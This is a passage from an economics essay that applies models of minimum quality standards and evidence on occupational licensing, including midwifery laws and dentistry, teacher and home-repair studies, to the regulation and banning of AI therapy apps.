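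The last row shows the standard that sellers would choose as a group, 0.61. It leaves only 39 sellers for 40 high-income clients, who bid the price up to the most they would pay for the service. Profits nearly double, even after subtracting what the expelled sellers used to earn, but the total is lower than with no standard. Leland found that a profession left to set its own standard is likely to set it too high. According to Healthcare Economist's summary, the standard could be too high or too low. A profession could set it too low if most of its members would fail a strict test.

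In Leland's model, a strict standard has a drawback for the profession because it excludes some of its own members. A ban on AI therapy excludes no therapists, so therapists who help to write one have less reason to stop at the level of strictness that is best for everyone. The same concern applies to the social workers' association that campaigned for Nevada's law, although its members also know more about therapy than most legislators do.

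### Reputation and training

Buyers in Leland's model never learn who is good. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1983, lets them learn with a delay. A firm with a good name can cut its quality to the legal minimum and keep charging the old price until customers notice. It will resist this temptation only if its good name brings in enough extra income, so good service must sell for more than it costs. In equilibrium the price is

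p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

where c(q) is the cost of quality q, q₀ is the minimum quality that the law allows, and r is the interest rate over the time that customers take to notice.

Suppose a good session costs $40 to provide, the worst legal session costs $10, and r is 0.5. The good session sells for $55, including a $15 premium. If the government raises the minimum standard so that the worst legal session costs $20, cheating saves the firm less, the premium falls to $10, and the good session sells for $50. Clients who want good sessions save $5 each, but those who wanted a session that costs less than $20 to provide can no longer buy one.

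An r of 0.5 is possible even when the interest rate is low, because slow learning by customers has the same effect as high interest. If the interest rate is 5 percent per period and customers miss a fall in quality nine times out of ten, the effective rate is 0.05 divided by 0.1, or 0.5. Premiums should therefore be largest for services such as therapy, where a client may take months to notice that quality has dropped.

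In this model, a higher standard hurts firms with good reputations because it reduces the premium that rewards them for building a good name. Yet some professions campaign for strict rules, so the model probably leaves out something that matters to them, such as protection from competitors. Orosel and Zauner (2011) later found that for many types of buyer preferences, the market offers only the minimum and the maximum quality. A higher legal minimum would then change what everyone at the bottom of the market buys.

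*Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) models a licence as a requirement to train. In Svorny's account of the model, training makes good work easier, which gives practitioners more reason to build a reputation for it, but only if the market rewards a good reputation. As in the table above, clients who value quality highly gain at the expense of those who do not, because the second group must pay for training they would rather do without. Shapiro found that the same groups gain and lose under certification. Licensing may still raise total surplus, but only if clients cannot see how much training a practitioner has.

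Svorny argues that licensing can also deter professionals from cheating their clients. If restrictions on entry raise doctors' incomes, a doctor who cheats patients risks losing those higher earnings along with the licence. Clients pay for this deterrent through higher prices.

### Models in which standards do harm

Leland's model assumed that better sellers have better alternatives elsewhere. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, revised the model to consider the case in which they have worse ones, as might be true of a gifted counsellor with few other skills that employers want. A low price then drives out the worst sellers first. Under this assumption, markets do not always supply too little quality, and licensing is not always desirable. Metzger agreed with Leland that buyers' ignorance generally damages a market, but concluded that this alone does not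 justify a standard.

Chambers and Weiss also focus on costs. They look for the best policy for a government that cannot observe quality either. If higher-quality units cost more to produce, good sellers can prove their quality by selling so little that a bad seller would not find it worthwhile to do the same. The best policy uses these differences in quantity to reveal quality, so it has to leave the worst sellers in the market. It therefore does not include a minimum standard, unless the best policy is to have no market at all.

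*Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2019) challenges the case for minimum standards more directly. It models a profession with a fixed number of skilled members and some charlatans, who sell a service they cannot deliver. Buyers know the odds of meeting a charlatan, so they pay less. Removing charlatans raises the price, partly because the service is more reliable and partly because fewer sellers are competing. Consumers get equal value for the first part of the increase but lose from the second.

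An invented example shows how this can happen even if the regulator makes no mistakes. Two hundred people each need one session, and the value of skilled help to them ranges evenly from $0 to $200. There are 60 skilled sellers and 40 charlatans, whose help is worth nothing. Each seller can see one client.

With all 100 selling, a client has a 60 percent chance of getting skilled help. The sessions go to people who value skilled help at $100 or more, the price is $60, and the buyers' total expected surplus is $3,000. If the regulator removes exactly the 40 charlatans, the remaining 60 sessions go to people who value skilled help at $140 or more. The price rises to $140, and consumer surplus falls to $1,800. The client who values skilled help most is no better or worse off, and everyone else who used to buy loses. Each skilled seller's income more than doubles.

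This result would hold even if charlatans injured their clients, as long as clients knew the odds, because the price would fall by the expected injury. But if clients believed that all 100 sellers were skilled, they would pay $100 for a 60 percent chance of help, and removing the charlatans could leave clients better off.

In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, telling consumers who the charlatans are also leaves consumers worse off, although it raises the combined welfare of buyers and sellers. A minimum standard lowers even the combined welfare, because it shuts out some skilled people who score badly on the regulator's measure. Berk and van Binsbergen want regulators to identify which of the model's assumptions fails in a given market, and to show that the failure matters enough to reverse the result. They do not conclude that governments should abolish all such rules.

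Berk and van Binsbergen trace their disagreement with Leland to different assumptions about the supply of skill. In Leland's model a higher price attracts better sellers, while in theirs it attracts only more charlatans. In an earlier version of the paper (Berk and van Binsbergen 2017), they argue that skill is fixed in the short run even in professions where more people could acquire it, because training takes years. Both models may describe the same profession at different times, with consumers paying more at first and perhaps getting better service later.

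### Which assumptions fit AI

Good sellers leave Akerlof's market because good service costs them more to provide. This is true of therapists, who could sell the hour to someone else. An AI company pays most of the cost of quality before the first conversation, when it prepares training data, consults clinicians and runs safety tests. A better model may cost more to run than a worse one, but one more conversation is cheap with either model. The main exception is a service with human monitors, like the one in the Dartmouth trial, where every conversation takes some of a person's time.

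Suppose every seller in the worked example has a cost of 0.05 per client, whatever the quality. Average quality is 0.5, clients will pay up to 0.75, and nobody has a reason to leave. The market does not collapse, so it does not need a standard to revive it. The result of Chambers and Weiss also does not apply, because the seller of a good app has no reason to sell less than the seller of a bad one.

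Clients' ignorance still does damage, but earlier, because a company will hesitate to spend millions on quality if clients cannot see the difference. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, model a similar case, in which high quality requires the same fixed investment however many customers a producer serves. Their producers are small and never serve the same customer twice, so without an auditor they always choose low quality. A standard can force producers to make an investment that the market does not reward.

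Professions often argue for common rules by claiming that bad sellers ruin the reputation of good ones. Evans and Guinnane are more sceptical of this claim. If customers can tell two groups apart and the groups' costs are unrelated, poor quality in one group does not change what customers believe about the other. A bad companion app need not damage trust in therapists, though it could damage trust in Ash if users think of all chatbots as one group.

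Because AI services can operate at large scale, a standard need not reduce supply as much as it would for therapists. Excluding a therapist removes that therapist's appointments, but one app can take in the clients of every app that fails. With the flat cost of 0.05, the service creates an average gain of 0.70 per client without a standard and 0.95 with a standard of one third, if the surviving apps serve everybody. The standard could in principle be stricter, as long as at least one good app passed and did not use its position to raise the price. Whether it would raise the price depends on how competition works when few firms remain.

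The fixed cost of meeting a standard can keep an app off the market even if each conversation costs little to provide. An app that could earn $20 million over its lifetime will not spend $30 million to qualify. Woebot's founder gave a similar reason for closing it. Leland's model also assumes that the government can measure quality, but the methods for testing therapy chatbots are still weak. A standard based on a poor test could remove the best app and leave millions of people without the service they use.

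Illinois requires a licensed human instead, so Ash's users cannot switch to a better app under the rule. Some of them will look for a human therapist. The assumption of a fixed supply of skill is realistic for therapists, because a state cannot train thousands of them in a year, so prices or waiting times should rise for people who already have one. The theory therefore supports a measurable standard for AI more strongly than a ban on AI itself, unless every available app is harmful and its users do not know it.

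AI advice only partly meets Leland's conditions. Better quality costs little to provide at the margin, which favours a standard. Demand for any one paid app is probably elastic because free chatbots are easy to find, which counts against a standard. Quality matters a great deal to people in a crisis, but many others may be content with a sympathetic listener. How much users value a low-quality service depends on their alternatives, and a mediocre app can be worth a lot to someone who would otherwise have nothing.

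Scale has mixed effects on reputation too. Svorny cites the economists Pauly and Satterthwaite, who argued that patients in large cities know little about each doctor because there are so many. By contrast, millions of people use the same few chatbots, so reviewers and researchers can study one product and inform all its users. But a company can change its model overnight, which makes last year's reputation a poor guide. Shapiro's mechanism works by letting good firms charge more, so it is much weaker where the service is free.

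In all the models of ignorant buyers described here, buyers are right about average quality. Real buyers may well be wrong about a product as new as an AI therapist. If users in the example with an average quality of 0.5 believe that it is 0.8, and the price is 1, they expect a service worth 1.2 and get one worth 0.75, so they lose 0.25 each on average. A standard of one third would raise the average value to 1 and eliminate the loss, even if the price did not change. Users receive this gain, whereas sellers received all the gain when the standard revived a collapsed market.

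Chatbot use is growing, unlike trade in the collapsing market that Akerlof described, where buyers trust too little. This growth is consistent with the advice being good, but also with people trusting it too much. These two cases call for opposite policies, and theory is not enough to tell them apart.

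## Theory: when firms compete on quality and price

A standard can help even people who judge quality correctly, if it makes sellers compete harder. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) shows how this can happen with two competing firms. Firms with similar products have to undercut each other, so one firm keeps its quality low partly to avoid a price war. A standard limits how much the products can differ. The lower-quality firm improves its product to comply, and the two compete harder on price. The higher-quality firm then improves its own product, even though it already met the standard, but this restores only part of the difference. Prices fall relative to quality, more people buy, and every consumer is better off.

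In Ronnen's model a better product costs more to develop but no more to sell. Software comes close to this.

### Two apps and one buyer

Suppose two apps, Premium and Basic, compete for the same buyers. A buyer gets t × s − p from an app of quality s at price p, where t is how much that buyer cares about quality. Across buyers, t is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it tends to be low for people with low incomes. Serving a buyer costs nothing. A buyer prefers Basic to buying nothing if t is above Basic's price divided by its quality, and prefers Premium to Basic if t is above the difference in price divided by the difference in quality.

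Chen and Serfes (2011), in *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*, give the prices at which neither firm would gain by changing its own:

Premium: 2s₁(s₁ − s₂)/(4s₁ − s₂)

Basic: s₂(s₁ − s₂)/(4s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁ is Premium's quality and s₂ is Basic's. Both prices have the quality gap, s₁ − s₂, as a factor, so both would fall to zero if the apps were identical. The table starts with Premium's quality at 1 and Basic's at 0.25, then adds a minimum standard of 0.5.

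| | No standard | Basic improves to 0.5 | Basic leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of Premium | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Price of Basic | 0.05 | 0.07 | – |
| Share buying Premium | 53% | 57% | 50% |
| Share buying Basic | 27% | 29% | – |
| Share buying nothing | 20% | 14% | 50% |
| Premium's revenue per person in the market | 0.213 | 0.163 | 0.250 |
| Basic's revenue per person in the market | 0.013 | 0.020 | – |
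| Consumer surplus per person in the market | 0.187 | 0.265 | 0.125 |

Consider a buyer with t = 0.25, who has little money to spend on quality. Without a standard, Basic is worth 0.0625 to her and costs 0.05, so she buys it and gains 0.0125. If Basic improves to meet the standard, its price rises to 0.07, but it is worth 0.125 to her, so her gain more than quadruples to 0.054. If Basic leaves the market instead, the only remaining app costs 0.50 and is worth 0.25 to her, so she buys nothing.

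Premium's maker loses almost a quarter of its revenue when Basic complies. In Ronnen's full model it also spends more on quality, but the table leaves this out because it holds Premium's quality at 1. Basic's maker can gain from a mild standard, even though it was already free to improve its app without one. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, explains that the standard commits the weaker firm to higher quality. Expecting this improvement, the rival raises its own quality further and competes less closely with Basic.

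### When the weaker firm leaves

Which column applies depends on what compliance costs. Suppose that one unit in the table is $100 a month and that a million people are in the market. Premium costs $40 a month and Basic $5. Basic brings in $16 million a year without the standard and $24.5 million if it complies. If compliance costs less than $8.5 million a year, Basic's maker comes out ahead. Leaving aside its other running costs, it earns less than before but still has a reason to stay if compliance costs between $8.5 million and $24.5 million, and it leaves if compliance costs more than that.

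Premium's maker earns $256 million a year without a standard, $196 million if Basic's maker complies with one, and $300 million if Basic's maker leaves the market. So it has reason to oppose a standard its rival can afford to meet and to support one its rival cannot. A large firm's support for strict rules is therefore poor evidence that the rules are good for users, although the firm may also have honest concerns about safety.

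A standard can also drive out a firm worth keeping. Suppose compliance costs $30 million a year. If Basic stayed, consumers would gain $94 million and the two firms would lose $52 million in revenue, for a net gain of $12 million after compliance costs. But Basic's maker would lose money by staying. When it leaves, consumers lose $74 million a year instead. If the government knew the firm's costs, it could keep the firm in the market with a subsidy of about $6 million.

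### Other costs, other kinds of competition

Ronnen's result depends on the quality gap shrinking. *Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) studies the case in which better quality raises the cost of each sale, as with a therapist's time or an app with human monitors. According to *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009), the gap may then widen. If it does, prices rise by more than the improvement is worth to buyers with low t. Those buyers and the stronger firm lose, while the weaker firm gains. But for many cost functions, a moderate standard still raises total consumer surplus. Crampes and Hollander assume that everybody buys one of the two products, so nobody can drop out of the market in their model.

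Another change is to let firms fix the amount they will supply and leave the price to adjust, roughly as a clinic does when it hires therapists for the year. Economists call this Cournot competition. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that even a mild standard then lowers total welfare. Firms compete less intensely when they set quantities, so before any standard they had less reason to choose very different quality levels, and a standard has less excessive difference to correct.

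In the two-app example, Napel and Oldehaver's formulas imply that when the standard raises Basic's quality from 0.25 to 0.5, the share of people who buy nothing rises from 27 to 29 percent. Our buyer with t = 0.25 is priced out in both cases, while someone with t = 0.28 buys Basic before the standard but not after it. Consumers as a group still gain, because buyers who care more about quality gain more than the others lose. Both firms' profits, net of the cost of quality, fall. In Napel and Oldehaver's version, the weaker firm's profit reaches zero when the standard is about twice the quality it would have chosen without one.

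App makers post prices and can usually accept any number of customers, so Ronnen's version suits them better. Valletti's would become more relevant if a shortage of computing power forced firms to limit how many users they served.

Pezzino describes a 1998 model by Scarpa with three firms, in which a standard forces the lowest-quality firm to improve. The middle firm then raises its own quality to set itself apart, which brings it closer to the top firm. The top firm now earns less from high quality, so it lowers its quality. Average quality and all three firms' profits fall. Consumers gain overall, but by less than the firms lose. In Pezzino's own model, three firms compete in quantities, and average quality rises, but total welfare still falls.

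Pezzino adds that the effect on a country's welfare may reverse if some firms are foreign. The same reasoning applies to an American state. Slingshot is based in New York, so Illinois legislators who consider only their own residents can ignore its lost profits, and they may choose a stricter rule than a national legislature would.

The top firm may also cut quality when buyers have tastes unrelated to quality. In *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella, 2003), some people simply prefer one brand, as users might prefer one chatbot's tone. The top firm responds to a standard by lowering its quality, and its customers, whom the standard was never meant to affect, end up worse off even though they pay less.

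### One seller with several versions

A monopolist may sell a poor version of its product on purpose, so that people who would pay for the expensive version don't buy the cheap one. A standard can force the firm to improve the cheap version, but the firm may withdraw it instead, leaving some buyers with nothing. Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1987) therefore found that a standard could raise or lower welfare. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (Besanko, 1988) found that a standard does not change the version sold to people who will pay for high quality.

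Chatbot companies do something similar when they offer a free version with weaker features or tighter limits. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, model products that are expensive to develop but cost nothing to copy or degrade. If the firm cannot sell degraded versions, more buyers get the full product. The firm also invests less in that product, because when it improves the product and charges more, it now risks losing customers altogether. A standard that only the best version could pass would have a similar effect, except that the quality of the best version could not fall below the standard.

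Dall'Ara and Sartori's model also shows a weakness in the example of Premium and Basic. If Premium is software, its maker can produce a copy of Basic at no cost by switching features off. Competition then drives the price of the second-best quality to zero, and only the firm with the best product makes money. Because buyers already get the second-best version free, a standard can do little to increase price competition. A standard above that version's quality would leave buyers with no free version, unless the leading firm chose to give away a better one.

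### When firms fall short of the standard

All these models assume that firms comply with the standard. Chen and Serfes report that a third of California's nursing homes still broke new staffing standards three years after they took effect. In their model, an inspector measures quality with some error and fines a firm in proportion to how far it appears to fall short. The weaker firm improves a little but stays below the standard and pays the fine. The stronger firm may be closer to the standard, so a small improvement does more to protect it from being fined by mistake. If the standard is strict, the stronger firm can improve more than the weaker one. The quality gap then widens, prices rise relative to quality, and fewer people buy.

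This can happen without any firm leaving, but the effect is very small in Chen and Serfes' numerical example. Raising an already strict standard increases the ratio of the higher quality to the lower from 5.1098 to 5.1102, which is still below the ratio of about 5.26 without regulation. A larger fine narrows the gap in the same example. The result is better read as a warning about ever-stricter standards with weak fines than as a case against standards.

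More accurate inspection can lower quality. If both firms already comply, they exceed the standard in case an inspection underrates them, and they can safely reduce that margin when inspections become more reliable. Tests of therapy chatbots are still unreliable, so a careful company may well aim higher than an outcome standard requires. But Chen and Serfes assume that users, unlike inspectors, see quality perfectly, which is doubtful for therapy.

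### Approval costs and free chatbots

The fixed cost of meeting a standard hurts small firms most. A $10 million approval costs $100 per user for an app with 100,000 users, but 10 cents per user for a chatbot with 100 million. A standard can therefore concentrate a market even if the same rules apply to every firm.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, offers some evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on data rules, cites estimates that the law lowered technology firms' profits by a modest 2.1 percent on average and raised production costs by 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The review considers it a more robust finding that the costs fell on small firms and that large firms benefited from the resulting concentration. The averages are a poor guide to the effect of quality standards on AI therapy, because a clinical trial could cost a small company far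 more than a privacy policy. The difference between small and large firms is more likely to carry over. The review favours India's approach, which reserves the heaviest duties for the largest data processors. For therapy apps this would have a drawback, since a small company's app can harm its users as badly as a large company's.

Free chatbots soften the effect of an exit on users but also make an exit more likely. Add to the example a free chatbot of quality 0.1 that the standard does not cover. The buyer with t = 0.25 still prefers Basic at first, but only just. If Basic leaves, she loses 0.005 instead of 0.0125, because she can fall back on the chatbot. Premium's price then rises to 0.45 rather than 0.50. Meanwhile, the most that Basic's maker could afford to spend on compliance drops from $24.5 million a year to $21 million, because the chatbot also competes for its customers. (If buyers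 overrate the chatbot, they may lose much more than these figures suggest.)

Some people may get most of an app's benefit, such as company at three in the morning, whatever its quality. *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (Kuhn, 2007) assumes that every buyer gets a basic benefit that does not depend on quality. Napel and Oldehaver report that a standard then raises total surplus only if this benefit is small compared with the value of quality. The case for a standard is therefore weaker for apps that mainly offer company than for apps that treat an illness.

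Illinois did not give Ash the option to improve, so only the last column of the table could apply to this case, with human therapists in place of Premium. Therapists compete with one another, so they cannot charge what a monopolist would. But the woman in Chicago is in much the same position as the buyer with t = 0.25, who cannot afford the better service with or without the standard.

If standards leave only a few large firms, those firms may find it easier to influence the rules. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998), in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, found that a high-quality firm can induce a weaker standard by committing to its quality before the regulator acts, and that welfare falls as a result. AI companies that adopt safety policies before legislators set rules could have the same effect, whatever their motives. A few large firms may also find it easier to agree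 on prices, though theoretical results differ on whether a standard helps them collude. An earlier model by Häckner suggests that it does when firms compete on price, because it makes their products more alike, and a firm with a distinctive product can earn good profits without colluding. Napel and Oldehaver find that a standard makes collusion harder when firms compete in quantities.

### Standards for the app and for the model underneath

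Many specialised AI products run on a general-purpose model that another company built. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of the two companies a safety standard should apply to. They assume that safety raises revenue, that the two companies share that revenue, and that the specialised product's maker adds to whatever safety the general-purpose model already has.

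Suppose the model's maker and the specialist share revenue equally, each unit of safety adds 1 to revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a standard, each adds 0.25, so the app's safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.19. Now suppose the law requires the finished app to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already achieves. The model's maker can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must then bring the app up to 0.49 alone or leave the market. The specialist adds all the safety and earns only 0.005, barely enough reason to stay in business, while the model's maker earns 0.245. Users get a slightly less safe app.

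Setting a standard for each company can avoid this. If the model must reach a quality of 0.5 and the finished app a quality of 1, each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.25, more than either earned without regulation. Each had been spending too little on quality because half the benefit went to the other.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not find this backfiring effect. It models one provider and several competing specialists, with different assumptions about what safety costs. In that model, minimum safety levels never reduce safety, whether they apply to the provider or to the specialists, but strict ones can make the provider leave the market or lead specialists not to use AI. Subsidies raise safety without that risk, but somebody has to pay for them. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so it can't be used to determine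 how strict a standard for therapy should be.

Whether a standard backfires therefore depends on the details of the economic model, but the possibility matters for therapy apps because many state laws bind the specialist and not the general-purpose chatbot. Both economic models also treat the AI provider only as a supplier, whereas a company such as OpenAI offers its own chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public. If a specialist that uses its AI model closes, the company loses a business customer but may gain that customer's users, so it has less reason to help the specialist comply.

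Fiercer price competition produces the benefits in Ronnen's model, but in AI markets it can harm consumers as well as help them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies specialists who pay to adapt a provider's model with their own data, though it does not model standards. Lower prices give the specialists less reason to pay for that work. Policies that increase price competition therefore benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, and computing is getting cheaper.

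## Studies of occupational licensing: prices, quality and professional incomes

About one in five employed American adults holds an occupational licence, and states often differ on which jobs require one. For example, 21 states license dispensing opticians, who fill prescriptions for glasses and contact lenses. Economists use these differences to measure how a minimum standard affects pay, prices and quality.

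### Pay and prices

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) used a national survey of 624,723 workers from 2015 to 2018 to compare each occupation in each state with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state. Licensing an occupation raised hourly wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, and cut the number of people doing the job by 29 percent.

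Together these figures imply that customers' total spending on the occupation falls by about 16 percent. In Kleiner and Soltas' model, spending would rise if licensing improved the service by more than it raised the price, so the drop means that customers lose. Their loss is small because they are willing to pay about 80 cents more for each dollar that licensing adds to the price.

Licence holders earn about 30 percent more than other workers, but they are older and better educated, so the licence accounts for only part of the gap. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier estimates that licensing raises earnings by 11 to 18 percent.

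Workers still bear most of the cost of licensing, because the raise does not fully repay new entrants for their training. People already in the job are often exempt from the new requirements ("grandfathered"), so they get higher pay without the extra training. This would explain why they tend to support licensing even where it makes later entrants worse off. A ban on AI therapy requires no new training from therapists, so they are all in the same position as the exempt workers. The 15 percent figure is not a forecast of their gain, which depends on how many clients would otherwise have chosen an app.

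The study's main weakness is that it measures quality by what customers will pay. Kleiner and Soltas assume that customers make no mistakes and that bad work harms nobody else. They acknowledge that licensing plumbers and electricians may stop misinformed people from hiring a handyman for a dangerous job, a benefit their method would miss. The same problem would arise in therapy, where clients' mistakes about quality are the main argument for a standard.

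The survey data also misreport who holds a licence. Only 66 percent of licensed practical nurses said they held one, although all of them need it. Kleiner and Soltas think this makes their estimates modestly too large.

Licensing appeared to have better effects in occupations where it was more common. If that trend continued to occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, licensing would raise customers' willingness to pay by 50 percent and do more good than harm. This is an extrapolation, because no state has unlicensed doctors to compare with licensed ones.

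### What customers of home-repair services notice

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied transactions on a large online platform for home improvement. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence. In states with stricter licensing requirements, fewer professionals competed for each job and customers paid higher prices, but they were no more satisfied and no more likely to hire someone.

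Satisfaction is a limited measure of quality. A customer can see that a new light works but not whether the wiring behind the wall is safe, and safety is the usual reason for licensing electricians. Research on platforms partly answers this objection. Blair and Fisher, who studied licensing on the home-services platform Angi, say that earlier studies of platforms found no improvement in objective safety measures either. *Does Angi Recommend Occupational Licensing?*, a summary of their work, reports that pool contractors became harder to find in New Jersey, relative to other states, after New Jersey began to license them. Fisher worked for Angi, which earns money by connecting customers with contractors and so has an interest in a large supply of contractors.

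These results only partly apply to therapy apps. Reviews can replace a licence where customers can tell good work from bad, at least after the work is done. A user's review of Ash would mostly report whether the conversations felt helpful, which is weaker evidence of quality than a homeowner's report that a roof was repaired.

### Teachers and dentists

In the 1990s and 2000s, some American states tightened the requirements for becoming a teacher to keep out weak candidates, while others loosened them to attract strong candidates who might otherwise have chosen another career. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* that both policies made sense. Strict rules deter weak candidates because they find the requirements hard to meet, and strong candidates because they have well-paid alternatives.

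To see which effect was larger, Larsen and colleagues recorded 37 kinds of licensing requirement in each state from 1991 to 2007. They combined these into an index of strictness and matched it to survey data on 26,280 teachers. They measured a teacher's quality by the average admissions test score of new students at the college the teacher had attended.

Larsen and colleagues found that when licensing requirements became stricter by one standard deviation, the quality of secondary school teachers at the 10th percentile rose by 0.14 standard deviations. They found no clear change in average quality or at the top of the range, and none among elementary school teachers. The improvement came from requirements to take academic courses in subjects such as mathematics and English. Teacher tests and background checks had no consistent effect.

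Larsen and colleagues found that a stricter standard raised the quality of the weakest entrants, as its supporters hoped, without clearly driving away the best. But they judged quality by how selective a teacher's college was, which is only an indirect sign of good teaching, and other studies disagree about whether teachers with better academic records get better results. The finding therefore doesn't show whether children learned more.

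The economists Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle came closer to measuring results in a 2000 study of dentistry. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, they compared the dental health of US Air Force enlistees who had grown up in different states. Enlistees from the states with the strictest licensing were no better off than the others, although strict licensing appeared to raise the price of basic dental care. Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston had found much the same among naval recruits in 1981.

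Recruits are young and fairly healthy, so they may not have needed the difficult work where a dentist's skill matters most. States also differ in diet and income, and in a comparison at one point in time, the effects of these differences can easily be confused with the effect of licensing. Most importantly, every dentist in the comparison had a licence of some kind, so the results can show whether a strict standard is better than a looser one, but not what would happen if anyone could practise dentistry without a licence.

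### Midwives and maternal deaths

The strongest evidence that a minimum standard has saved lives comes from American childbirth in the early twentieth century. In 1900, most women gave birth at home, about half of them with a midwife, and only eight states required midwives to be licensed. Nearly half of childbirth-related deaths were from puerperal fever, an infection that a birth attendant could carry from one mother to the next.

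Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to license midwives. Anderson and colleagues compared the change in maternal death rates after these laws with the trend in states that had not changed their rules. They had data from both before and after the law for 18 of the 22 states. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or about 44 per 100,000 births, from an average of 648. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War, so if all the benefit went to their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18 percent.

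General improvements in hygiene probably do not explain the decline in maternal deaths. Better hygiene should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, but Anderson and colleagues found no fall in either when states passed the laws. Maternal deaths also did not start to decline before the laws took effect. The following figures come from their estimates, converted to percentages.

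| Where, or by what cause | Change in maternal deaths after licensing |
|---|---|
| States that required only basic instruction | −5% |
| States that required an examination | −5% |
| States that required graduation from a midwifery school | −13% |
| States with an above-median black share of population | −9% |
| States with a below-median black share | +1% |
| Cities and towns of more than 10,000 people | −9% |
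| Smaller places | −4% |
| Deaths from puerperal fever | −8% |
| Deaths from other causes | −7% |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Anderson and colleagues could not rule out that all three types of requirement worked equally well, and the estimate for smaller places is not clearly different from zero. According to accounts from the period, officials enforced the laws more strictly in cities, which fits the larger effect there.

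The main weakness is that states may have begun other health programmes at about the same time, and the researchers could not observe all of them. Every estimate shows a decline in deaths, but its size depends on the method. In data for individual cities, licensing appears to have cut deaths by 19 to 22 percent, but by only 6.7 percent after an adjustment for each city's own trend.

Licensing does not seem to have reduced the number of trained midwives. Census records suggest a small increase, though it could be chance. The records mostly leave out untrained women who helped neighbours give birth, so nobody knows whether the total amount of help fell. Some states still let certain unlicensed people deliver babies. Utah allowed it in communities without a licensed practitioner, and Missouri exempted women who did not practise midwifery as a profession or charge for it. North Carolina began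 requiring midwives to wash their hands more than twenty years before it began requiring them to hold a licence.

### Why the old and the new results can both hold

About one mother died for every 154 births in the period Anderson and colleagues studied. When a service is that dangerous, even a modest improvement saves many lives. Most home repairs are much less dangerous, so a better standard prevents less harm but still affects prices.

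The effect of licensing also depends on the quality of unlicensed practitioners. Many midwives had no training before the laws, so simple instruction in cleanliness could make a large difference. Most modern studies compare trained practitioners with others who have slightly more training. For example, Anderson and colleagues cite research on present-day nurse-midwives, which found that requiring a doctor to supervise them did not affect birth weight or injuries to babies but made caesarean sections more likely.

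The early midwifery laws were also often easy to comply with. In eight of the 18 states, applicants could qualify by taking basic lessons from a public health nurse or county health officer. An easy requirement that teaches something important can improve a service without greatly reducing its supply. A licence that takes years to earn will exclude more people, and the last year of training may teach less that matters to clients than the first week.

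The results may differ partly because researchers measured different outcomes. Deaths are unmistakable, and in childbirth they were common enough to show up in state records. A modern study based on customer ratings could miss a rare disaster that licensing had prevented. The modern results are therefore good evidence that stricter licensing often doesn't improve everyday service in ways customers notice, but weaker evidence about rare and severe harm.

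Like early untrained midwives, bad therapy apps may contribute to deaths, although nobody knows how often they do. Trials and audits of the software would be needed to show whether the apps are as poor as those midwives were. Under the midwifery laws, a midwife could take a few lessons and carry on working, but under the Illinois law no improvement would make Ash legal without a licensed human conducting the therapy.

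Several doctors at the time proposed abolishing midwifery, which is the closer parallel to Illinois. Studies from the period found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. Doctors overused forceps and brought infections from their other patients. They may also have taken on the more difficult births, so the comparison probably makes them look worse than they were. Still, it suggests that abolishing midwifery could have caused more deaths, even though licensing saved lives in the same years.

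A licence can make a service easier to get. Kiser (2024), in *Provider Choice, Home Births, and Health Outcomes*, used birth records from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. The new licence gave families more choice of provider. A licence for AI providers, like the ones legislators proposed in Idaho and Iowa, would similarly loosen restrictions in a state that bans AI therapy, but it would add restrictions in a state that has none.

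### Effects by income and area

Most of these studies report averages, which can hide large differences between customers. Suppose licensing raises the price of a $100 service by $15 and the average customer values the improvement at $12, in line with Kleiner and Soltas' figure of 80 percent. That customer loses $3. A richer customer who values the improvement at $20 gains $5, and a poorer one who values it at $6 loses $9 or stops buying. (The $20 and $6 are invented, because Kleiner and Soltas did not estimate effects by income.)

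Carroll and Gaston suggested in 1979 how licensing could lower the quality of what people receive, even if it raises the quality of licensed work. Some people would do the job themselves or buy an inferior substitute, and the poor would probably suffer most from this. Professionals might also spend less time with each client, and settle where they like to live instead of where people need them, which would probably hurt rural areas most. Someone who could not afford a therapist in 1979 might have turned to a self-help book. Now they also have a free chatbot, which may be much better or much worse than the book.

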